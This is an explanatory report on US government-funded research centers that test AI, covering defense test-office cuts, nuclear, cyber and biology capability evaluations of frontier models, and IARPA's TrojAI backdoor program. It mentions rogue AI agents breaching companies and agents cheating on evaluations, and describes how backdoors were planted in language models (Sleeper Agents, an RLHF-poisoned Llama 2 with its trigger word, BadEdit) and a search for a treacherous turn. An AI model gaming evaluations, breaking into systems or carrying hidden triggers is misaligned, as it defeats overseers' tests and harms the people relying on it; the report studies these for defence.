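The office had been preparing for AI. By 2023 it had a chief learning and artificial intelligence officer, Kristen Alexander (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). In December 2024 it issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

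Less than six months later, on May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate any work that the law didn't require and to cut its civilian staff to 30. He also ended contractor support, including IDA's. According to CBS News, he estimated in his memo that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, at an office that cost roughly $377 million to run. Hegseth argued that DOT&E was doing redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

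Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had 126 civilian positions before the cuts, with people in 106 of them. The staff has since grown back a little. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the authorized civilian positions by area, starting from a lower total:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
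|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapon programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

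Action officers told GAO that they had been given more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The officers have an interest in the size of their own office, but GAO independently concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

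When IDA's support stopped, action officers lost access to its central store of test data for about two months. Relying on an FFRDC carries this risk because long-term ties let a center build up knowledge and data that nobody else has, and the sponsor can lose access to both when it stops work on a contract. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data repository. By June 2026 GAO was again describing IDA's center as DOT&E's source of analytical support, which suggests that at least some of the work had resumed.

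Congress has tried to protect the office through the 2026 defense authorization act, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job, including resources for FFRDC contracts. In an August letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cited this requirement and argued that GAO's findings showed the Pentagon was not meeting it.

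Their letter also objected to the removal of DOT&E's public reports. In March, DOT&E had promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to work with FFRDCs and others on testing AI, autonomy and other new technology. By July 31 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covers the lawmakers' demand for an explanation. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to find out what operational testers have learned about any weapon, including those that use AI.

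GAO's review covered weapons in general, so it doesn't show how much AI testing suffered. Testing of AI may be more at risk than testing of other technology because the Pentagon wants AI quickly. Rapid programs often use a purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition, and as of February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid some tests.

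Oversight elsewhere in the Pentagon has not made up for DOT&E's loss of staff. In August 2025 the department moved CDAO under its research and engineering directorate, which already contained the developmental testing office and sponsors several of the research centers. One under secretary is therefore responsible both for speeding up the adoption of AI and for much of the checking. DOT&E is outside that directorate, so the move made its independence more valuable.

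A new AI strategy in January 2026 then put more emphasis on speed. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that, a month later, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions.

### Effects on purchases

Testing affects at least when the military gets what it buys. In December 2025, GAO reported that defense programs had cited problems found in testing as one cause of delays. That finding covers all kinds of weapons and doesn't separate the research centers' work from that of the military's own testers.

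There is less evidence about AI. Neither the assurance framework nor CDAO's account of JATIC names a purchase that a center's finding changed, delayed or stopped. CBS News could not determine which programs lost IDA's help in 2025, so there is little public record of what that work was.

One innocent explanation is that good testing often makes a dramatic decision unnecessary. CDAO's slides describe test results as feedback that helps developers choose which data to collect, which labels to correct and what to work on next. If a center found that the aircraft detector failed in haze, the developers might add hazy images to the training data months before anyone had to approve the purchase. The finding would have improved the system, but no contract would show it. An outsider couldn't distinguish this from a case in which the program manager read the report and ignored it.

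## How the centers test commercial frontier models

The centers also test AI models that no agency has asked them to assess for purchase. Private companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A model that drafts letters may also be able to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2024, MITRE and the Energy Department's national laboratories, most of which are FFRDCs, have been trying to measure how much these models help with such harmful tasks.

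Companies can hire chemists and security experts, but their staff ordinarily can't see classified information about nuclear weapons, so they can't judge whether a model's answer on the subject is accurate enough to be dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes evaluating nuclear risks as "challenging for a private company acting alone." In an executive order, the Biden administration told the Energy Department's laboratories to help evaluate frontier models, including their biological capabilities, as OpenAI (2024) noted when it announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

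The centers' tests of commercial frontier models are mostly capability tests, which measure what a model can do when someone tries to make it do something harmful. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for the harmful act. For example, in a capability test, testers might tell an AI agent to break into a simulated network, while in a propensity test they might give the same agent a routine maintenance job and record whether it breaks into anything. Capability tests are more useful for assessing the risk from malicious users, and propensity tests for assessing the risk that the model itself will misbehave.

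### How a test crosses the security barrier

A laboratory that knows which answers are dangerous can't share that knowledge directly with a company. It can bring the company's model into its own secure environment, or it can turn its knowledge into something harmless enough to share. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, did both. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), their partnership began in April 2024, and they also looked for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments.

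The result was a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and benign. Anthropic describes how the two sides built it:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment.
2. NNSA then wrote a list of signs that distinguish talk of nuclear weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
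3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. This meant that Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations.
5. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

The government's experts could tell Anthropic that a label was wrong without explaining the physics. Such a correction still reveals some information, but much less than a technical document would.

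The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic, where few Claude users ask about nuclear weapons at all. The perfect score on benign prompts is also limited evidence that the classifier rarely flags benign conversations. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were benign, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still get all 80 right about 45% of the time.

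The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. While the Middle East was in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic reported no error rates for real traffic and did not publish the findings from NNSA's year of red teaming. It thanked the Energy Department's laboratories without naming them, so it is unclear which centers did the work.

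### MITRE's tests of hacking ability

MITRE's project, OCCULT (Offensive Cyber Capability Unified LLM Testing), needed much less secrecy. It began in spring 2024 and measures how well language models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. Marissa Dotter, one of its leaders, told Infosecurity Magazine in 2025 that most existing tests were one-off exercises or covered narrow skills, such as solving hacking competition puzzles.

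*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) presented the method with three trial benchmarks. One is a multiple-choice test of what a model knows about attackers' methods. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was the first to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* gives its score as 91.8% on 183 questions, against 85.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a difference of about 12 questions.

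Multiple-choice tests show only that a model can recognize a good answer, so OCCULT also has models act as attackers inside CyberLayer, a MITRE simulator that responds to typed commands as a real network would. The team records which tools a model chooses, how it adapts and how easily a defender could detect it. On these tests, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did much better than earlier models.

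Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Mixtral, so MITRE could test them without their developers' cooperation. It organized the tests around its public ATT&CK catalog, and the work grew out of a decade of its internal research on autonomous cyber operations. OCCULT is therefore evidence of MITRE's expertise in cyber operations more than of the value of classified knowledge.

The results are old. If a model from early 2025 could already answer nine in 10 questions, the test is of little use for comparing the much stronger models of late 2026. The simulator should stay useful longer, because MITRE can make its networks harder to attack. The team planned to share its tools and was considering a center where different groups could evaluate AI agents together.

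### The Los Alamos biology study

Biology is also difficult to test because a person can know how to do an experiment without being able to do it. Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI set out to measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model, in a working laboratory. As a safe substitute for more dangerous work, participants had to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin over three days.

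In July 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for experts and novices to use GPT-4o, which had vision and voice capabilities. The final study included only novices, who typed their questions to a later model, o1. Volunteers had found the voice and video version distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues randomly assigned five Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience to use the internet and five others, also with no laboratory experience, to use the internet plus o1.

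| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

(The paper's text is inconsistent about second attempts in the internet group. The table follows its results for each participant.)

These numbers are far too small to show that o1 helped. Four people finished on the first attempt, and if o1 had made no difference, at least three of them would still have been in its group about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes both groups look more capable than they would have been alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and claim only that the results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's public summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological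 research* (2025), presents the findings less carefully, as showing ways that AI can improve novices' skills.

A larger civilian trial has since provided better evidence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes 153 participants who had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks. Half of the participants had access to leading models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, although the group that used them did better on 16 of the 17 steps. Those models probably gave novices a modest benefit at most, but the result may not apply to newer models.

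In the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that trials like theirs take weeks to months, too long to repeat for every new model. They recommended running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then building automated tests for those points. Los Alamos paid for the pilot with its laboratory directed research and development funds, and OpenAI supplied the models and some technical advice.

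### CAISI and the laboratories

Testing of commercial frontier models now runs mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST originally called the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most accounts of its work call it CAISI.

Its main link to the centers is a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), formed in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Energy Department and 10 of its national laboratories among the first members, along with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). Members develop evaluations and conduct red teaming together. By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies.

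Companies give CAISI access to models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that refusals don't hide the model's capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. A laboratory could therefore examine an unreleased model, but NIST's announcement does not identify any that has done so.

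The division of labor depends partly on whether the work is classified. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks and has it coordinate with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. CAISI publishes some results, including assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In late 2026, NIST was seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which Los Alamos had struggled to do.

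The newest public test came from a company, Scale AI, which in October 2026 released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models, which generally scored about 50%, and that the best scored roughly 67%. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale developed the benchmark. Scale keeps the data private because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests.

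In December 2025, MITRE and NIST announced a separate partnership, the Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure. These centers are for applying AI to industry and infrastructure, and they do not give MITRE a role in evaluating frontier models. Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, describes one of the centers as a way to speed up the use of AI in manufacturing.

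### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 moved the most sensitive cyber testing toward the intelligence agencies. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."

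Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory license. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department, and the order does not mention FFRDCs, UARCs or national laboratories. The NSA could still ask a center for help. It already sponsors an FFRDC at the Institute for Defense Analyses, but there is no public evidence that this center tests frontier models.

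The White House finished the voluntary framework in August. More than a month later it had not released the document, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the final version gives the centers any part in the tests.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs as third-party assessors. She objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She suggested MITRE's defense center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

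### Tests of what models tend to do

According to the public record, the centers test commercial models almost entirely for capabilities. OCCULT measures how well a model attacks when told to, and the Los Alamos study measured how well people worked with a model's help. The nuclear classifier is a safeguard that looks for dangerous conversations, and it doesn't test whether Claude has harmful tendencies.

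DualChem comes closer to a propensity test. Scale found that models answered most questions even after rating them as potentially dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse as the risk rose and the benefit fell. But this is a tendency to comply with users, and Scale is a company, not one of the centers. CAISI has also published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which is closer to the concerns of alignment researchers, but CAISI is a government body and not one of the centers either.

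The gap matters because the two kinds of test need different conditions. Removing a model's safeguards makes sense when evaluators want to know the most harm it could help with, but it also changes the model's behavior, so the results are a poor guide to how the released version will act. To study tendencies, evaluators need to observe the released version in situations that don't look like a test.

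Recent events have made it harder to ignore what models tend to do, as well as what they can do. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. A capability test might have predicted that the agents could break in, but a score for hacking skill doesn't estimate how likely they were to do so when nobody wanted them to.

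MITRE could adapt its simulator to test whether agents running on commercial models take unauthorized actions while doing ordinary jobs. The centers may already run such tests in secret. The closest published example is TrojAI's attempt to produce a "treacherous turn," but it used small agents in simple environments rather than commercial models.

### Arguments for and against using the centers

The best argument for using the centers is that answering some questions requires people who can see classified information. This argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret, and weaker for biology and chemistry, where universities and companies employ many of the experts. In cyber operations, MITRE built a useful test from public material, though the NSA presumably knows about methods missing from public catalogs.

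The other main argument is neutrality. Liu points out that FFRDCs don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. A testing company that hopes to sell services to those developers has a harder time staying independent. But the centers she names are less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors three of them, and the NSA itself sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which would be checking the work of the agency that pays for it.

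Closer ties with AI companies could also weaken the laboratories' neutrality. In the Los Alamos study, for example, OpenAI both supplied the model and advised the researchers. Closer ties bring security risks as well. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that entangling AI companies with the laboratories responsible for the nuclear deterrent has important implications for national security.

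Speed is a more practical problem. New staff may wait months for a security clearance, and researchers who aren't US citizens generally can't get one, which excludes many people in AI. Defense FFRDCs also have a yearly limit on staff time. The Los Alamos paper appeared 17 months after OpenAI announced the project, by which time o1 was about a year old. A laboratory trial like that would be hard to fit into the 30 days Executive Order 14409 allows. Automated tests would fit, but a center has to build them in advance and replace them as models improve.

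Private groups can be much faster. SecureBio, a nonprofit, had access to early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with the biology filters turned off. It published a summary of its tests, reporting that the model outscored every human expert on its fixed question sets. The Energy Department's laboratories have published few tests of frontier models, and those tests are old. Outdated equipment probably isn't what slows the laboratories down, since they have some of the world's most powerful computers.

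Secrecy also limits what a company can do with a result. If a cleared laboratory finds that a model gives dangerous nuclear advice, it may be able to tell the developer which answers to block but not why they are dangerous. The developer then can't publish the evidence for rivals to learn from. Anthropic partly avoided this by offering its method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Those companies can copy the process, but each would still need NNSA to check the results.

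## Whether the results reach alignment research

Reaching alignment researchers can mean that a center publishes its results, that those researchers cite them or use the center's data and software, or that the results change how those researchers train and test models. Publication is easy to confirm, but such changes are much harder to trace.

TrojAI provides the most evidence because IARPA designed it to be open and because alignment researchers also study hidden triggers. But most accounts of the program's influence come from the people who ran it.

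### What anyone can read or download

IARPA's program page links to the TrojAI leaderboard, datasets, documentation and final report. Outsiders can also get some of the models that NIST once kept hidden for scoring. For example, the Commerce Department's data catalog has a download link for NIST's *rl-colorful-memory-sep2024-test*, the test set from one of the last reinforcement learning rounds.

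As TrojAI was ending, SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an interview with program manager Kristopher Reese, said the program's final report "may or may not be publicly released." The published version is dated January 2026, about 13 months after the last round.

Reese told SIGNAL Media that the program's teams had produced slightly more than 150 publications. The final report lists 127 and says the list is incomplete. By a hand count, 71 of the listed titles mention trojans, backdoors or poisoning. Many of the others are about general machine learning, such as recurrent neural networks, or software engineering, such as recovering source code from finished programs.

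The research centers wrote few of these papers. Going by the authors listed in each entry, only four came from the T&E teams, three from NIST and one from APL. The performers, mostly university groups and companies, wrote nearly all the rest. The publication count therefore mainly measures the research that IARPA bought from the performers, while the centers mainly produced the tests.

The list omits some of the centers' work, including a 2021 paper by APL's Chace Ashcraft and Kiran Karra on triggers for reinforcement learning agents, and the paper on topic-based triggers by Keltin Grimes and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute. It also omits *Backdoors in DRL* (2025), in which APL researchers describe four simulated environments for studying trojaned deep reinforcement learning (DRL) agents. The centers' share would still be small if these three papers were added.

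### Whether alignment researchers cite it

Reese said in the interview that much of TrojAI's data "really seems to be a standard" for AI safety research on poisoning attacks. The final report claims more broadly that the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research. Neither source gives the number of outside papers that cite the program or use its data.

Even if every researcher who studies poisoned models used TrojAI's data, researchers who study models' goals might never have heard of it. Both groups may describe their work as AI safety.

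The best check would be to count citations of TrojAI in alignment papers on backdoors and hidden goals, and in AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards (the reports companies publish about new models). Without that count, there is no good basis for saying whether alignment researchers rely on TrojAI or ignore it.

Any count of citations would need to account for publication dates. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known alignment paper on backdoors, came out in January 2024. TrojAI's first round with large language models was in April 2024, so the paper could not have used those models. If it didn't cite the program, that would be weak evidence of neglect. Papers from 2025 and 2026 on auditing models for hidden goals would be a fairer test, because everything was available to download by then.

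### The Alan Turing Institute's use of TrojAI

Reese's main example of outside use is the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which did not take part in the program. He said the institute relied on TrojAI data for a presentation at a Black Hat security conference and used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. He was probably referring to the 2024 Black Hat presentation *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, whose abstract describes a way to detect backdoors in real time but does not mention TrojAI.

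The institute's research paper is more loosely connected. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a simulated environment where an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava, taken from Ashcraft and Karra's 2021 paper. They also borrowed that paper's idea of an in-distribution trigger, which is made from things that belong in the agent's normal surroundings. Their trigger was a cross of lava squares, much like the one in TrojAI's tests. But they trained their own agents, one clean and one with a backdoor, instead of downloading TrojAI's.

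The researchers first showed that triggers resembling normal input can defeat an existing defense, which filters what an agent sees and removes anything that doesn't look normal. In the video game Breakout, the defense removed an artificial white square in the corner of the screen. It failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of tiles, because a missing tile looks like part of the game.

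The team then looked for the trigger's effects inside the agent:

1. The researchers recorded the activity of the agent's artificial neurons over 10,000 episodes without the trigger.
2. They set limits on normal activity, treating the lowest 2% and highest 2% of values as unusual.
3. In each new episode, the detector counted how many values fell outside the limits.
4. If the count was too high, the detector reported a trigger.

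The best version detected 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3% of the others. These are good results for a simple method that needs no examples of the trigger, but they come from one backdoored agent and one type of trigger. The researchers suggest in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, that a self-driving car could hand control to its driver when the alarm goes off. If each trip counted as an episode, a 3% false alarm rate would mean about 30 unnecessary handovers in every 1,000 ordinary trips.

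Vyas and colleagues also criticize the TrojAI challenge itself. They note that the lava round supplied about 300 models for training and testing, and argue that the challenge requires too much training to be practical for someone who has bought a single agent and can't afford to train hundreds more. The Turing Institute's research therefore supports Reese's claim that outsiders built on the program's work, but it is a poor example of outsiders using the program's main product, its collection of models.

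The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, funded the research under a project on cyber defense. In this case, an idea from a US defense laboratory reached researchers working for a British one.

The Alan Turing Institute released its detector, *Neural Watchdog*, as free software. Its software index entry showed eight stars, which users give to projects they like, and no forks, which are copies made for further development. These are weak measures, since people can use software without starring or forking it, but they give no sign of wide adoption.

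One case of reuse is also consistent with IARPA's disappointment that so few outside researchers took part. Reese and colleagues say the datasets helped researchers around the world develop new methods, but they don't say how many researchers.

The evidence for MITRE ATLAS is even less direct. The lists of companies that helped expand it don't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but anyone can use the catalog without joining the project.

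### Effects on what researchers do

The Turing study shows that a center can influence other people's research. Vyas and colleagues wrote that Ashcraft and Karra had briefly raised the idea of in-distribution triggers, and said they knew of no further investigation of it. APL's paper therefore gave Vyas's team both a question and an environment to study it in. But they approached the subject as a security problem, in which a malicious insider or supplier tampers with training.

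Government expertise has also changed how at least one leading AI developer works. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with help from the National Nuclear Security Administration, but the classifier guards against harmful users and does not contribute to alignment research.

Neither Reese's interview nor the final report names an alignment team that changed its methods because of TrojAI. Neither is the most likely place to find such a case, because researchers rarely say where they got a small idea about how to run a test. Interviews with the people who design alignment audits might be more likely to reveal any such influence than a search of published papers.

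Reese mostly hopes for other kinds of influence. He told SIGNAL Media that he would like commercial antivirus software for AI models and an organization, like the product safety tester Underwriters Laboratories, that checks models before the government buys them. According to the final report, other programs at IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plan to continue the work. These plans would mainly benefit buyers and security teams.

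### What TrojAI took from alignment research

The evidence that ideas move the other way, from alignment research to the centers, is much clearer. The final report discusses *Sleeper Agents* at length. In that study, researchers trained one model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Training the model on inputs designed to provoke the behavior sometimes taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely instead. Reese and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods might not be enough against a determined saboteur and could create a false sense of security.

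The evaluators also borrowed a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that a laboratory at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, had poisoned for a 2024 competition to find hidden triggers. The laboratory poisoned the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers often use to make a model helpful and harmless. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The laboratory reversed the choices for prompts with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata," so the second model learned to score harmful answers to those prompts highly.

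The poisoned model refused when the evaluators asked it for help robbing a bank, but agreed enthusiastically when they added the trigger. They then examined attention, a measure of how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes, and found that the trigger word received an unusually large share. The finding is modest because the evaluators already knew the trigger and the detailed comparison used a single request. Although the chapter is called "Natural Trojans for Large Language Models," all the poisoned models in it had deliberately planted trojans.

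According to its copyright notice, the Software Engineering Institute wrote the final report's section on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. One experiment borrowed methods from Anthropic's research with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that each will correspond to a recognizable idea.

The institute's researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully." Some features seemed meaningful, responding to words about quantity or music, for example. The researchers then checked whether the trigger activated different features from ordinary text. They used the harmless word "talkative" as a control to distinguish the trigger's effect from that of any unusual word.

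They found no feature that clearly belonged to the trojan. Some layers of the poisoned model showed differences, but similar differences appeared when the researchers compared harmless texts with each other. They had only one poisoned model, so the result doesn't show that the method can't work. Linear probes, a simpler technique that Anthropic had tried on its sleeper agents, did much better at recognizing when a trojan was active, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. However, training them required labeled examples of the trigger.

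### The trigger-recovery competition

The institute's most direct contact with civilian interpretability research was a competition at SaTML, the academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that also hosted the ETH Zurich contest. The organizers planted 16 trojans in an image classifier and told entrants what 12 of the triggers were. Each team had to use its own method to produce pictures of the triggers from the model. The organizers then showed the pictures to 100 people, who tried to identify each trigger from eight choices.

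This tested something that TrojAI's leaderboard did not measure. An engineer repairing a model needs to know what activates the bad behavior as well as how likely the model is to contain a trojan. Automatically reconstructed triggers often look like colorful noise.

The institute entered a method called FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion). FEUD first adjusts an image patch step by step until the patch makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. It also steers the patch away from looking like that answer. If the trojan makes the model see a bullfrog, for example, a picture of a bullfrog would produce the same answer but reveal nothing about the trigger. Next, a model trained on images and text captions the patch. Finally, an image generator uses the patch and the caption to make a more natural picture.

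FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition. The final report gives its results for the 12 triggers that the entrants knew about:

| Type of trigger | Share of people who identified each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the image | Clownfish 92%, smiley emoji 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
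| Style applied to the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

Random guessing among eight choices would be right 12.5% of the time, so FEUD's pictures of style triggers did not help on average. The final report says that most competitors also did badly on style triggers. FEUD was designed mainly for patches. Its success with everyday objects is encouraging because such triggers can occur by accident.

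The entrants knew these 12 triggers, so they could tell whether their pictures looked right and adjust their methods. The final report gives no FEUD results for the four secret triggers. Those results would have better indicated how FEUD would perform in a real investigation.

### The search for a treacherous turn

The T&E teams also tested an idea from alignment research, Bostrom's "treacherous turn," by trying to produce it in small agents. No agent developed the behavior through ordinary training, although the evaluators could easily plant it.

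The planted cases make the negative result more informative because they show that the agents' networks could produce the behavior, so ordinary training must have failed to find it. This may be because an agent learning by trial and error would have to discover both halves of the strategy by chance, behaving well under observation and badly afterward, before it could earn the full reward.

The final report describes these experiments in one paragraph and doesn't say how many agents the evaluators trained. The number matters because if a behavior appears in none of *n* independent training runs, its true rate in runs of that kind is probably below about 3/*n*. Thirty runs without a treacherous turn would leave open a rate of up to about 10%, and 300 runs would leave open a rate of up to about 1%.

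Even thousands of runs would be weak evidence about a frontier model, because an agent in a simple simulation can learn at most to act one way when a signal is on and another way when it is off. A positive result would not by itself have shown that the agent was deceptive, since it could learn that rule without anything resembling a plan to deceive. The experiment suggests only that this behavior doesn't appear automatically whenever the rewards favor it.

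### Possible reasons for a gap

If alignment researchers do make little use of TrojAI, release rules are the easiest of several possible explanations to reject, because the models, the code and most of the papers are free online. The rules could still have delayed the final report, and they may well keep other work by the centers from the public.

Separate conferences are a somewhat better explanation. At least 17 of the 127 papers on the program's list appeared at computer security conferences, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Only one entry lists an event with "safe" or "safety" in its title, a 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. Researchers tend to read the work of people they meet, and may miss a paper that describes a familiar problem in unfamiliar terms. But this separation isn't very hard to overcome. The Software Engineering Institute did so by entering a competition,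 and most of the papers are available as free preprints.

The two fields also make different assumptions about who is looking for the fault. In TrojAI, the defender has received a finished model from a stranger and can't see how it was trained. A frontier developer checking its own model has the training data and earlier versions and can retrain it, so some of what made TrojAI difficult doesn't apply.

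The faults may also differ. TrojAI's official language models had highly reliable triggers, while the accidental cues that Dubiński and colleagues found often had no effect. A detector built for reliable triggers might miss weaker ones. The Software Engineering Institute tested this using the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, from TrojAI's first round with large language models. On models with less reliable trojans, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

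Alignment researchers also plant backdoors on purpose, so different assumptions can't be the whole explanation. *Sleeper Agents* used backdoors as a substitute for deception that a model might learn by itself. This work requires models with known hidden behavior, which TrojAI produced in bulk.

The more likely problem is that TrojAI's models don't suit this purpose and are easy to replace. Few of them are large language models, and even those are small by current standards. Planting a backdoor has also become easy. Reese and colleagues describe a published method, BadEdit, that put trojans into models of up to 6 billion parameters using only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts. An alignment team can choose a current model and plant the exact behavior it wants to study, as the Turing researchers did with their lava agents.

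TrojAI's testing method would be harder for an alignment team to replace. A team that looks for a backdoor it planted itself may unintentionally tune its detector to that backdoor. NIST's hidden test models avoided this problem, but such a test needs an independent organization to run it.

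## Whether staff move to AI safety work

Staff who change jobs could connect the research centers with alignment research even if neither side reads the other's papers. For example, an engineer who has run hidden tests for an intelligence agency may be unable to publish the results, but can still use the skill at an AI company or a safety nonprofit.

Nobody appears to have published a count of staff who have moved from the centers to AI safety work. The evidence consists of press releases, news reports and official biographies, mostly about senior people. These describe moves into AI security, government evaluation of models and policy research. None describes a move into alignment research, such as work on training models to have the goals their developers intend.

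### Mikel Rodriguez at MITRE and Google

Mikel Rodriguez directed MITRE's AI and autonomy center when MITRE released the threat matrix that became ATLAS. He later worked at Google DeepMind. MITRE (2025) announced on July 30, 2025, that he was returning as a fellow, a title it gives to a small group of senior technical experts.

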